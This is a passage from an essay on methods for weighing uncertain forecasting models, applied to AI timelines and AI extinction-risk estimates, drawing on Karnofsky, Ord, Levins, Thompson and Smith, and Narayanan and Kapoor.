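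Halstead's discount also assumed that the model's forecasts were more likely to be too early than too late. Within three months, new evidence of faster progress led Halstead and the rest of the group to bring their own forecasts forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say that even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of the speed-up they now inferred at less than 4%. Halstead was right to doubt the model, but this evidence suggests that its forecasts were too late.

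### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

A second method treats a model as a noisy measurement rather than as something that either works or fails. Holden Karnofsky set it out in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. He was criticising donors who ranked charities by calculated benefit per dollar, however rough the calculation. He argued that a very high estimate from a rough method is probably high largely because of error, so donors should adjust it towards their prior, the value they would have expected before seeing the calculation.

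One of Karnofsky's examples is a website that ranks beers by readers' scores. The site treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews scores only 3.97, while a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88. The ten extra reviews act as a prior, which matters less as evidence accumulates.

Models don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky measured reliability by the likely size of the error. If the prior and the model's error both follow normal distributions, or bell curves, the adjusted estimate is an average of the two values. Each value's weight is one divided by the square of its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread:

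adjusted estimate = (prior ÷ p² + model's output ÷ m²) ÷ (1 ÷ p² + 1 ÷ m²)

where p is the standard deviation of the prior and m that of the model's error. A worked example published by GiveWell uses people's heights. The prior is 69 inches, with a standard deviation of 3. A measurement with a standard deviation of 30 inches gives 100 for one man and 20 for another. After adjustment their heights are 69.3 and 68.5 inches, so a fivefold difference in the measurements has almost disappeared.

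For the time until a technology arrives, averaging logarithms makes more sense, because forecasters are more likely to be wrong by some factor than by a fixed number of years. Suppose a forecaster's prior is 30 years and a model's output is 4 years. If the two are equally uncertain, the adjusted estimate is the square root of 30 × 4, or about 11 years. If the model's error is twice the prior's, the model's weight falls from a half to a fifth, because the formula squares the errors, and the estimate becomes 30^0.8 × 4^0.2, or about 20 years.

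| Model's error compared with the prior's | Estimate with a prior of 30 years | Estimate with a prior of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 6 years | 5 years |
| Equal | 11 years | 6 years |
| Twice as large | 20 years | 8 years |
| Four times as large | 27 years | 9 years |

Two people with very different priors nearly agree after taking a good model into account, but a poor model barely changes what either of them believes.

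The two methods can lead to different plans. Suppose someone gives the model's forecast of about 4 years an even chance of being sound, and would otherwise expect a wait of 30 years. They should prepare for arrival in about 4 years or about 30, but shrinkage gives a single estimate of 11 years, which they consider unlikely. Shrinkage suits a model with many small errors, such as those from biased surveys and imprecise growth rates, while the formula of Ord and colleagues suits one that may have missed something decisive.

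### Karnofsky and Ord

Karnofsky and Toby Ord, lead author on the collider paper, disagreed about how far their methods matched. Their dispute centered on a thought experiment called Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger threatens to harm an enormous number of people unless the listener pays. The listener might reason that even a 0.01% chance of such vast harm justifies paying. By that reasoning, a stranger could extract money from anyone by naming a large enough number of victims.

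Karnofsky's formula does not reward the stranger for exaggerating wildly. Suppose the prior for the value of an action has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the stranger claims a value of X, and the error in that claim has a standard deviation of X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. By contrast, multiplying each claim by a fixed 0.01% chance that it is right gives 0.1 for a claim of 1,000 and 100 for a claim of a million, so the stranger can raise the result by exaggerating more.

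In the comments below the essay, Karnofsky said that the collider paper used one of the methods he had argued against. Ord replied that he too adjusted estimates towards a prior, and that his paper was consistent with the rules of probability. He thought a normal or log-normal prior was wrong for cases like the mugging and the collider. A bell-curve prior gives very extreme values almost no probability, so an extreme estimate with a large margin of error barely changes it. If the world occasionally produces extreme outcomes, people who use the formula will dismiss some real ones.

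In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) objected to people who raise a tiny probability to one in a million merely because their model might be flawed, and then multiply it by an astronomical number of lives. Nobody can apply such a minimum consistently. If each of ten million lottery tickets had a one-in-a-million chance of being the only winner, their probabilities would add up to 10, but the total cannot exceed 1.

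Ord and colleagues can accept this, and they note that nobody could run a lottery without using probabilities below one in a million. A mistake in the lottery's calculations gives no reason to favour any particular ticket, so each ticket's chance of winning stays tiny even if the calculations are wrong. Their method raises an event's probability only if the event would be reasonably likely should the argument fail, and that requires a separate argument.

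### Who chooses the numbers

Both methods need inputs that nobody can measure, as Karnofsky acknowledged. A donor setting a prior for a charity that treats children for worms could base it on similar charities, all health charities or all charitable spending. David Barry, a commenter on the GiveWell essay, showed how much such choices matter. He started with an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it described one of the best charities. He then calculated a prior of $4,500 if charities varied widely in effectiveness and $260 if they varied much less.

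Karnofsky's answer was to rely on intuition and say so. He thought his mind drew on far more experience than he could write into a formula, though he admitted that a gut feeling could be an excuse for believing what one wants. His argument is more persuasive for charities, since he had studied many of them, than for a technology nobody has seen. Critics can also check a published formula more easily than a feeling.

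Recent experience with AI shows how hard it is to choose a prior. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. Anyone who used their view as a prior because of those records, and adjusted a forecast of faster progress toward it, would have made that forecast worse.

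A low prior may still be right for some future developments. Tadepalli (2026) warns in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people are now changing their minds too quickly. The new evidence is about automating AI research, and it doesn't show that the resulting AI would soon surpass experts in other fields, where data may be harder to collect. A forecaster could reasonably drop a sceptical prior about AI research and keep one about medicine or law.

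### Doubting the doubt

The collider paper's own argument might be flawed, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. They add that no argument can fully allow for its own failure, because that would take a further argument, which might also fail. They argue that the chance of a flaw in their reasoning changes little. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and a reported probability of one in a billion should be taken at face value, and a 10% chance that the answer is one in a million. The overall probability is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

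The reply works because one in a million is so much larger than one in a billion that it dominates the average. The reply doesn't work for moderate probabilities. If there were a 90% chance that Halstead was wrong to adjust the model at all, the forecast for 2030 would be 69%, only one percentage point below the model's 70%.

Some critics worry that the method would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove for certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil with a catastrophe, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause one as dropping it, and the two risks cancel out. In contrast, physicists had described specific ways that colliders might do harm. This difference is real, but somebody still has to judge when a mechanism is plausible enough to count, because the formula doesn't include a test for that.

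Ord and colleagues asked for further work on the missing probabilities by a group that included people from outside physics. They did not call for a ban on the Large Hadron Collider, and they correctly expected it to start without this work.

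## The case for weighing several models and rough judgements together

Someone who discounts a model needs a fallback, usually other models, expert opinion or loosely similar cases. A forecaster can also consult all of these from the start. Karnofsky argued for doing so in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), which contrasts two ways of reaching a decision.

Sequence thinking means breaking a question into steps, making a best guess at each and accepting whatever follows. Cluster thinking means looking at the question from several perspectives and weighing their conclusions against each other. A perspective can be an elaborate model or a crude observation, such as "similar plans have usually gone badly". In cluster thinking, an uncertain perspective can have only a small influence on the decision, however large the benefits it predicts.

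Karnofsky compared two imaginary charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, and Charity B funds research that might one day help people settle in space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then discounts the estimates. The thinker halves A's figure twice, once for optimistic evidence and once for doubts about the organisation. The thinker cuts B's by 95% because the calculation is speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts seem to prefer A, and by another 95% because charities like A have a better record.

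Discounting divides A's estimate by 4 and B's by 8,000. B's estimate is still higher if it started out more than 2,000 times A's, which is easy to reach by counting everyone who might ever live in space.

### How the cap works

A cluster thinker considers the same facts but keeps them separate. The thinker first notes which charity each perspective favours and how strongly, then limits each perspective's weight according to its robustness, and finally adds up the limited weights. Karnofsky used "robustness" to mean roughly how likely a perspective's conclusion is to survive more information and thought. He offered no scoring system, so the numbers here are only an illustration.

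| Perspective | Favours | Strength claimed | Limit | Strength counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation of lives saved | B | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Quality of the organisation | A | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Expert opinion | A | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Record of similar charities | A | 2 | 3 | 2 |

B wins by 1,000 to 5 without limits, but A wins by 5 to 1 with them, even if the claim for B rises to a million. To change that result, B's supporters would have to make their calculation more reliable, which would raise its limit. If it became as dependable as a good engineering calculation, it would settle the question by itself, and both ways of thinking would give the same answer.

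Karnofsky's main reason for the cap is that one bad guess can ruin an estimate that multiplies many probabilities. He cites Hanson's argument for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, which has ten steps with a probability of 50% to 80% each. At 65% each, the combined probability is about 1.3%. If one step should have been 1 in 100,000, the combined probability would be about 1 in 5 million. Discounting the result may not help much, because the person who made the mistake also chooses the discount.

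Karnofsky also points out that successful forecasters in finance and politics tend to combine models and distrust outliers. But they can compare their combined forecasts with results and adjust the weight they give each model. In the comments below the essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt noted that people using Karnofsky's approach are often trying to predict something that nobody has been able to measure. For a new technology, the weights are therefore guesses too.

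### What a single chain does better

Karnofsky preferred cluster thinking for final decisions but believed the world needed more sequence thinking. A chain of explicit steps gives critics something to dispute, and it can lead to conclusions that conventional opinion would have ruled out. Karnofsky had at first resisted several ideas that he later considered extremely important, including some people's views on which global catastrophes were most worrying. He had seen them as naive chains of logic and underestimated how much work had gone into them.

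He also thought that people often need sequence thinking to understand a subject well enough to make good predictions in radically unfamiliar situations. This is a large concession when it comes to new technologies. Cluster thinkers often include the perspective that conventional wisdom is right and that strange conclusions need unusually strong support. For a technology without precedent, that perspective will nearly always count against predictions of big changes, whether or not the changes are coming.

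A careful single model could include every consideration in the table, so a separate way of thinking may be unnecessary. Carl Shulman, another commenter, argued that astronomical differences between options often come from uneven comparisons, such as counting the effects on future generations for one cause but not for another. Vaccinating children affects future generations too, so a consistent calculation would narrow the gap between the charities. Karnofsky agreed, but expected that the result would still depend on a few guesses that reasonable people could make very differently. He thought cluster thinking tolerated mistakes better because it doesn't require anyone to get every part right.

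The cap can also hide important information. Robert Wiblin asked readers to imagine that astronomers find that the universe is 10²² times larger than they had thought. A cluster thinker who had already given the space charity the highest score for potential impact would not change the ranking. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that its failures fall mostly in the cases that matter most. Nick Beckstead worried that several trivial reasons, such as rudeness and company policy, could outweigh one uncertain warning of a nuclear meltdown.

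Karnofsky replied that an argument's robustness only limits its weight, so a moderately certain argument can still count for a lot if the stakes are high. That would cover a warning from an engineer at the plant, but it is less clear whether it would cover one based on a model that nobody can test.

Beckstead saw another danger in his own thinking. Someone with ten arguments for a view can give up one and rely on the other nine without asking whether the same mistake affects them too.

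### Averaging and multiplying probabilities

Forecasters who want a number can combine their models' probabilities directly. The simplest way is a weighted average. Suppose that three models give a 70%, 20% and 2% chance that a technology will arrive within ten years, and a forecaster gives them weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15:

0.6 × 70% + 0.25 × 20% + 0.15 × 2% = 42% + 5% + 0.3% ≈ 47%

Because a probability must lie between 0% and 100%, the third model can change this average by at most 15 percentage points. Averages of dates have no such limit. If the third model predicted arrival in 1,000 years, the average date would be at least 150 years away, even if the other two models predicted arrival next year. Averaging the probabilities of arrival by each date is therefore safer.

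Averaging also keeps unlikely outcomes in the forecast. If two of the models rule out an outcome and the third, which has a weight of 0.15, gives it a 40% chance, the average is 0.15 × 40%, or 6%.

In multiplicative pooling, a forecaster multiplies together the probabilities that the models give to an outcome, does the same for the outcome not happening, and rescales the two products to add up to 100%. If one model gives an outcome a probability of zero, the pooled probability is also zero, whatever the other models give. The plain version counts every model in full, but in the geometric version the forecaster first raises each probability to the power of the model's weight. For the example above, the geometric version gives 0.7^0.6 × 0.2^0.25 × 0.02^0.15, or 0.30, for arrival and 0.46 for no arrival, which rescales to a 40% chance of arrival.

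| Probabilities from the three models | Weighted average | Geometric pooling | Plain multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 2% | 47% | 40% | 1% |
| 70%, 20%, 0.01% | 47% | 23% | 0.006% |
| 70%, 70%, 70% | 70% | 70% | 93% |

The second row shows how much influence multiplication gives to an extreme model. Lowering the third probability from 2% to 0.01% has almost no effect on the average but nearly halves the geometric result. In the last row, plain multiplication raises the probability to 93% because it treats the three models as separate pieces of evidence, while the other methods treat their agreement as repetition. Jacob Steinhardt, who helped Karnofsky with the mathematics, observed that geometric pooling assumes the models depend heavily on one another, whereas plain multiplication assumes they are independent.

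Cotton-Barratt thought people were choosing between two false assumptions, either that exactly one model is correct, which would justify an average, or that every model provides independent information. He also showed how easily duplicates distort a result. Two equally weighted models at 70% and 20% average 45%. If someone adds a slight variant of the first model, also at 70%, the average rises to 53%, although the forecaster has learned almost nothing. Splitting the first model's weight between its two versions restores the 45% average.

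In a supplement to the essay, Karnofsky combined models by giving less weight to the more uncertain ones, using the same formula as for shrinkage towards a prior. Beckstead tried this on two models, one valuing an action at 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10 and the other at 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100. The formula gives about 1,089, which is practically impossible under either model. Karnofsky defended the result because the first model was so much more certain. Cotton-Barratt thought that when confident models disagree this widely, one of them is probably badly wrong, and a forecaster should go back and look for the mistake. His advice seems better for new technologies, where a model's stated uncertainty is often another guess.

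### When agreement counts as evidence

If wide disagreement suggests a mistake, agreement might be a reason for confidence. Levins (1966) made a well-known argument for this in ecology, in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. He explained that a faithful model of an ecosystem might need 100 equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Biologists therefore have to use models with false simplifications, and it is hard to tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications.

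Levins proposed building several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models all led to a similar result, he called it a robust theorem, reasoning that the result was then unlikely to depend on any one model's simplifications.

One of Levins's examples was the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve broad niches, meaning they can live in a wide range of conditions. His first model had two kinds of environment and assumed that fitness declines in the same way for every type of organism as conditions move away from that type's ideal. The second allowed a continuous range of environments and fixed the total fitness that a species could spread across them. Both models left out genetics and looked for the best-adapted population, so he added a third with a single gene that came in two versions. All three models supported the claim.

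He also described two models whose agreement meant little. In the first, a standard equation for a population with limited room to grow, species that breed faster have smaller populations on average. The second, a quite different model with many predators and prey, gave the same result. Levins found that in both models a high growth rate also made an overcrowded population crash faster, an effect nobody had intended, and that this produced the result. Adding outside predators to the first equation can reverse it. If a habitat has room for 1,000 animals and predators remove 10% of them a year, a species with a growth rate of 20% settles at 500 animals, and one with a growth rate of 50% settles at 800.

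Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that models may agree only because of what they have in common. If biologists knew that at least one of the models was true, any result they all shared would have to be true. But biologists use Levins's method when they know that every model is false or don't know whether any is true, and Orzack and Sober argued that agreement is then no evidence about the world.

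In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) answered his critics by dividing each model into a core that all the models share and a part that varies between them. If the result follows from the core combined with each variable part, and those parts cover all the reasonable alternatives, then the core alone is enough to produce the result. We need observations to find out whether the core is true. Levins's reply is convincing, but he concedes much of what his critics wanted, since agreement among the models provides no support for the assumptions they all share.

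In *Robustness Analysis* (2005), the philosopher Michael Weisberg considered what happens when farmers use a pesticide that kills both an insect pest and its predators. In the simplest model, the ratio of predators to pests is proportional to the pests' growth rate divided by the predators' death rate. If the pesticide lowers the growth rate from 1 to 0.8 and raises the death rate from 0.5 to 0.7, the ratio falls by 43%, so the pests become more common relative to their predators.

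The simplest model also predicts that both populations will rise and fall forever in a regular cycle. That prediction fails once the model includes crowding among the prey, but the pesticide result still holds. It also holds when the model limits how much a predator can eat.

Weisberg concluded that such a result holds only if the common structure exists in nature and nothing else interferes. He thought biologists could trust the step from equations to real animals because they already had evidence that such equations describe populations well. *Strategies of model building in population genetics* similarly defends robustness as "if not confirmation, then something near enough". Forecasters of advanced AI have less evidence of this kind, because their growth curves have not been checked beyond the early doublings.

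### Three methods in August 2026

In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimated the arrival of Automated Coder by three methods, based on the time horizon, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company. Each forecaster gave the methods weights, and the model averaged the results. Kokotajlo found that with his parameters, all three methods gave almost the same date. He took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident in the forecast.

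The methods use different data. The time horizon comes from timed tasks, uplift mostly from staff surveys, and revenue from sales. If METR had chosen unrepresentative tasks, that would not have affected what customers paid Anthropic.

However, the three methods shared one model of growth. Each method estimated how much effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of AI software) an Automated Coder would need. The shared model then calculated when a company would have that much, allowing for future investment and AI's contribution to research. If investment falls short of the forecast, all three dates will be too early. In Levins's terms, the growth model is part of the core, so agreement among the methods can't support it.

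Kokotajlo also chose the parameters for all three methods himself, and some left plenty of room for judgement. For the revenue method, a forecaster must guess how fast revenue will grow and how high it will be when Automated Coder arrives. The leading company's revenue had recently grown about tenfold a year, but the group expected growth to slow and used median rates of fivefold to sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, the forecast wait is 20 months if Automated Coder requires 20 times today's revenue, and 46 months if it requires 1,000 times.

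Kokotajlo said he guessed the parameters without working out the answers in his head. He and his colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, though Lifland had seen those of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. They acknowledged that they might still have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. In 2014, Cotton-Barratt warned against relying on agreement among models that someone had to "massage" into agreeing. There is no sign that Kokotajlo did this deliberately, but a person who already expects a certain date may find the guesses that lead to it more plausible.

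The value of the agreement depends on how strongly the methods' errors are correlated. Suppose that each method is typically wrong by 12 months, and that every pair of methods has the same correlation between its errors. The typical error of their average is then:

12 months × √[(1 + 2 × correlation) ÷ 3]

If the methods' errors are unrelated, their average is typically wrong by about 7 months. This rises to about 10 months if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 11.6 months if the correlation is 0.9, which is barely better than using one method alone. Kokotajlo became only slightly more confident, which would be reasonable if the correlation was fairly high.

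In a fourth comparison, he judged that events were moving about 75% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which would put Automated Coder in mid-2027. He therefore moved his forecast one month earlier. He had helped write that scenario, so this comparison, too, was a product of his own judgement.

A better test would be to have different people set the parameters for each method without seeing one another's results. The group's forecasters already disagreed. In the discussion of the update, a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for a later milestone had not converged, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. When one person gets similar dates from several methods, that agreement is weaker evidence if another person can use the same methods and get a noticeably different date.

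### Including models in which progress stalls

All three methods assume that AI will keep improving until Automated Coder arrives. In a June 2025 comment on titotal's critique of *AI 2027*, Gregory Lewis argued that anyone who wants a better toy model should use a wide range of models, including some with slower-than-exponential growth and some in which progress stalls. He would have given the *AI 2027* model very little weight among them. Of the six curves titotal drew to fit the same data, only one levelled off.

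Lewis's point follows from arithmetic, because a weighted average can never be lower than its lowest component. If every model in a collection gives at least a 90% chance of Automated Coder by 2035, so will the average, whatever the weights. Suppose a forecaster with several models, all at 90%, adds one in which progress stalls and the chance is only 10%, and gives it a weight of 15%. The average falls to 78%, close to the 80% that Halstead reached by judgement, and the chance that Automated Coder has not arrived by 2035 rises from 10% to 22%.

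The forecaster still has to choose how much weight to give the stalling model. The faster progress reported after August 2026 is a reason to give less weight to an early stall, but it is weak evidence about any ceiling that AI has not yet reached. Cutting the weight from 15% to 5% would raise the forecast for 2035 from 78% to 86%.

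## The case for giving an untested model no weight

A forecaster who cuts a model's weight from 15% to 5% has replaced one guess with another. Some critics would give a model no weight at all until it has been shown to follow from well-tested theory or has correctly predicted data that its builders had not seen. Until then, the model may help people find useful questions, but its output should not change anyone's probabilities or plans.

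Thompson and Smith supply much of the reasoning for this view, though their own position is milder. They call the world inside a simulation "model-land", where the equations are correct by definition. Suppose a forecaster runs a simulation of AI progress 10,000 times with varying parameters, and Automated Coder arrives by 2030 in 7,000 of the runs. That 70% follows from the equations and the parameter ranges the forecaster chose. Anyone who reads it as a 70% chance in the real world implicitly assumes that the model's structure is perfect.

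Running a model more times doesn't fix a faulty structure. In weather forecasting, a tiny error in the starting conditions can grow into a large one, which is known as the butterfly effect, so forecasters run a model from many slightly different starting points. Thompson and Smith describe a "hawkmoth effect", in which slightly wrong equations can make the forecast for a chaotic system badly wrong even when the starting conditions are exact. Most models of AI progress are smooth growth curves, so small errors needn't grow in this way, but repeated runs still can't reveal a missing factor. Before 2008, many central banks used models with no financial sector, which couldn't have produced a banking collapse however many times they were run.

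### Two ways out of model-land

One way to justify giving a model weight is to test it repeatedly on outcomes that were not used to build it. These tests also show how far ahead its forecasts are useful. Today's weather models could produce a forecast for this date next year, but it would contain less information than a record of past temperatures for the time of year.

One of the two researchers advised the START Network, a group of humanitarian charities, on heatwaves in Pakistan. Forecasts there were reliable several days ahead, which left enough time to protect vulnerable people. For some other hazards, Thompson and Smith expected the forecasts to contain almost no information, in which case the charities should decide on social, economic and practical grounds. They write that using a misleading forecast because it is the best available is "a nonsense". This directly challenges Lifland's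 defence of the "least bad" model.

The other option is to rely on expert judgement about how the model relates to reality. In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took the range covering the central 90% of its models' results for global temperature in 2100. Its experts judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside that range. This raised the chance of a temperature outside it from 10% to about 33%, a bigger change than years of refining the models might have made.

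Thompson and Smith would let experts vouch for a model that nobody can fully test, and they say the choice is not "model-land or nothing". But the experts need grounds for their judgment. Climate scientists know the physics and can check whether a model reproduces the past climate. Halstead made the same kind of correction when he lowered his model's 70% to 60%, but he had much less to base it on. Anyone who thinks that nobody has the relevant expertise will take the stricter view.

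### Probabilities of extinction from AI

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took roughly that view of estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They had no objection to such estimates as research, or to companies using them, but they objected to governments using them, because a government must justify restricting what people may do. A forecaster can try to justify a probability from past cases, theory or personal judgement, and they found all three too weak.

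Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. Choosing a different reference class of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low figure, as titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, but that figure would describe today's AI and not the systems people worry about.

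Good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests indicate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nothing similar exists for AI. Some researchers have used guesses about the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider those assumptions much shakier than the asteroid ones, and the estimates don't address loss of control.

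That leaves personal judgement. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about threats to humanity. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 differed enormously:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
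| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. Track records cannot settle the disagreement either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet showing reliably which forecaster was better would take about 100 million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

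The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Their scores therefore give no reason to prefer 3% to 0.38%, or the reverse.

This argument is strongest for rare and distant events. A forecast that gives Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 is easier to check, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of such milestones if forecasters define them clearly. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argued that probabilities make forecasters accountable because others can see who predicts AI progress accurately. This accountability works for milestones, but skill at predicting benchmark scores may not carry over to predicting extinction.

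Narayanan and Kapoor were less cautious about their own conclusion that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader reasonably asked how they could know this, since someone who can't estimate a risk will struggle to say which policies raise it. In their essay, they place the burden of evidence on those who want to restrict freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but doesn't show what a restriction would do.

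### What Narayanan and Kapoor have written since

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor extended their doubts to the rest of the cost-benefit calculation. They argued that nobody can reliably estimate the benefits lost by restricting AI, and that limiting who can build it might make catastrophes more likely. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they accepted that precaution is sometimes warranted, but wanted a stronger justification for rules that restrict activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burden people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking.

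They have also paid more attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said their framework was correct unless and until something like this caused a sudden break in progress. In a note on Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan said that regulating a fully closed loop of self-improvement was more important and tractable than limiting computing power.

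*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. The organisation plans to give AI agents long, open-ended research projects, because most existing tests use tasks whose success is easy to verify. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The three researchers still offer no probability of disaster, but they are collecting the kind of evidence that could justify giving a model some weight.

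### Small probabilities that nobody has argued for

Even the 1% weight that some people would give an untested model can decide the matter if the model predicts enormous stakes. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell made this point in a passage that David Thorstad, another philosopher, quotes and criticises in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on the blog Reflective Altruism.

The "time of perils" hypothesis is that the risk of human extinction is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% this century. If it stays at 20% in every later century, eliminating this century's risk adds one century to humanity's expected future. If it falls to 0.01% in every later century, eliminating this century's risk adds about 2,000 centuries. Someone who gives the hypothesis a 1% chance expects a gain of about 21 centuries, 20 of which come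 from a hypothesis they think is almost certainly false. At one in a million, the hypothesis would add only about ten weeks, so the expected gain depends almost entirely on the choice of 1%.

Thorstad objects that nobody has argued for the 1%. He thinks a strong and initially implausible claim needs extensive argument before it gets a non-trivial probability, and that being unable to rule it out is not enough. In an online discussion of the post, one participant imagined asking seven-year-olds whether gravity weakens with the square of distance, the 20th power or the 200th. Someone trying to be cautious might give the correct answer a weight of 93.4% and each of the others 3.3%. When the distance between two objects halves, the force rises fourfold, but the weighted average of the three predictions is an increase by a factor of more than 10⁵⁸. The person choosing the weights hasn't seen the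 overwhelming evidence against the 200th power.

Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread his 1%, which was meant to illustrate how expected value works. He also argued that people disagree about which claims are implausible, so neither side can treat its own prior as the default and require the other to do all the persuading. He thought Thorstad was far too confident about the limits of technology over the next two thousand years. Another participant added that people want to avoid extinction and will probably work to reduce the risk, which gives the time of perils hypothesis some support that an arbitrary hypothesis would lack.

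Chappell is right that calling something "implausible" is a judgement about priors. Still, a reader who starts at a probability of one in a million needs a reason to move to 1%, and an illustration doesn't provide one. The objection is weaker against models of Automated Coder, which at least start from measured trends.

### When a formal model is worse than none

JWS, the commenter who thought that a bad formal model can be worse than none, gave two examples from economics. In the 1961 edition of his bestselling textbook, Paul Samuelson put Soviet output at about half of US output and suggested that it might overtake it as early as 1984 or as late as 1997. To catch up by then, the Soviet economy had to grow two to three percentage points a year faster than the American one. The range of dates reflected uncertainty about that gap, but not the possibility that central planning would stop producing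 growth.

The 1961 edition of Paul Samuelson's textbook *Economics* projected that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one in 23 to 36 years. The 1980 edition moved the dates to 2002 and 2012, which were still 22 to 32 years away. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without overtaking the United States. Anyone who had simply assumed that the Soviet economy would stay well behind would have made a better forecast.

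In a 2011 paper, the economists David Levy and Sandra Peart compared American textbooks of the period. Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner had been more tentative than Samuelson about Soviet growth, although their politics were to the left of his. Levy and Peart attributed this caution to the two writers' doubts about simple models that left out institutions. The comparison supports JWS, but it is one case, and people remember it because the forecast failed.

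JWS's other example is *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. They reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of national income had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year since the Second World War. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the paper in support of spending cuts. In 2013, Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin obtained the spreadsheet and found that a formula had left out five of the 20 countries. They calculated a corrected average of 2.2% growth a year.

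The spreadsheet error accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Most of the rest came from missing data and from counting every country equally, however many years of high debt it had. New Zealand's single year, with growth of −7.6%, counted as much as Britain's 19 years, which averaged 2.4%. A plain average of those two figures is −2.6%, while an average over all 20 years is 1.9%. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but defended their weighting, and pointed out that growth was still lower at high debt in the corrected figures.

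"Growth in a Time of Debt" summarised past data rather than forecasting something new, so it is an imperfect parallel. But it shows that a precise threshold can gain a lot of authority before anyone outside has checked the calculation. However, Herndon and his colleagues could find the mistakes only because there was a spreadsheet to examine.

### Deciding without the model

Giving a model no weight means keeping the probability one had before seeing it. Someone who already thought AI had a 20% chance of arriving early should stay at 20%, not drop to zero. Critics of the strict view suspect that in practice, people who ignore a model will act as if little will change.

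People often start from scepticism. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sympathises with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but finds none of the arguments for scepticism about AI decisive. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and an AI did so in July 2025. But sceptics are sometimes right. On one coding benchmark described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, forecasts were close to 90% and the best score was nearer 80%.

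The rule for choosing policies can also introduce a bias towards no change. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit, prevents 100 units of damage if a certain AI disaster would otherwise occur, and has no other use. It is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 1%. Their rule excludes it at any probability, as if the chance were zero. The reader who questioned their conclusion asked why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high.

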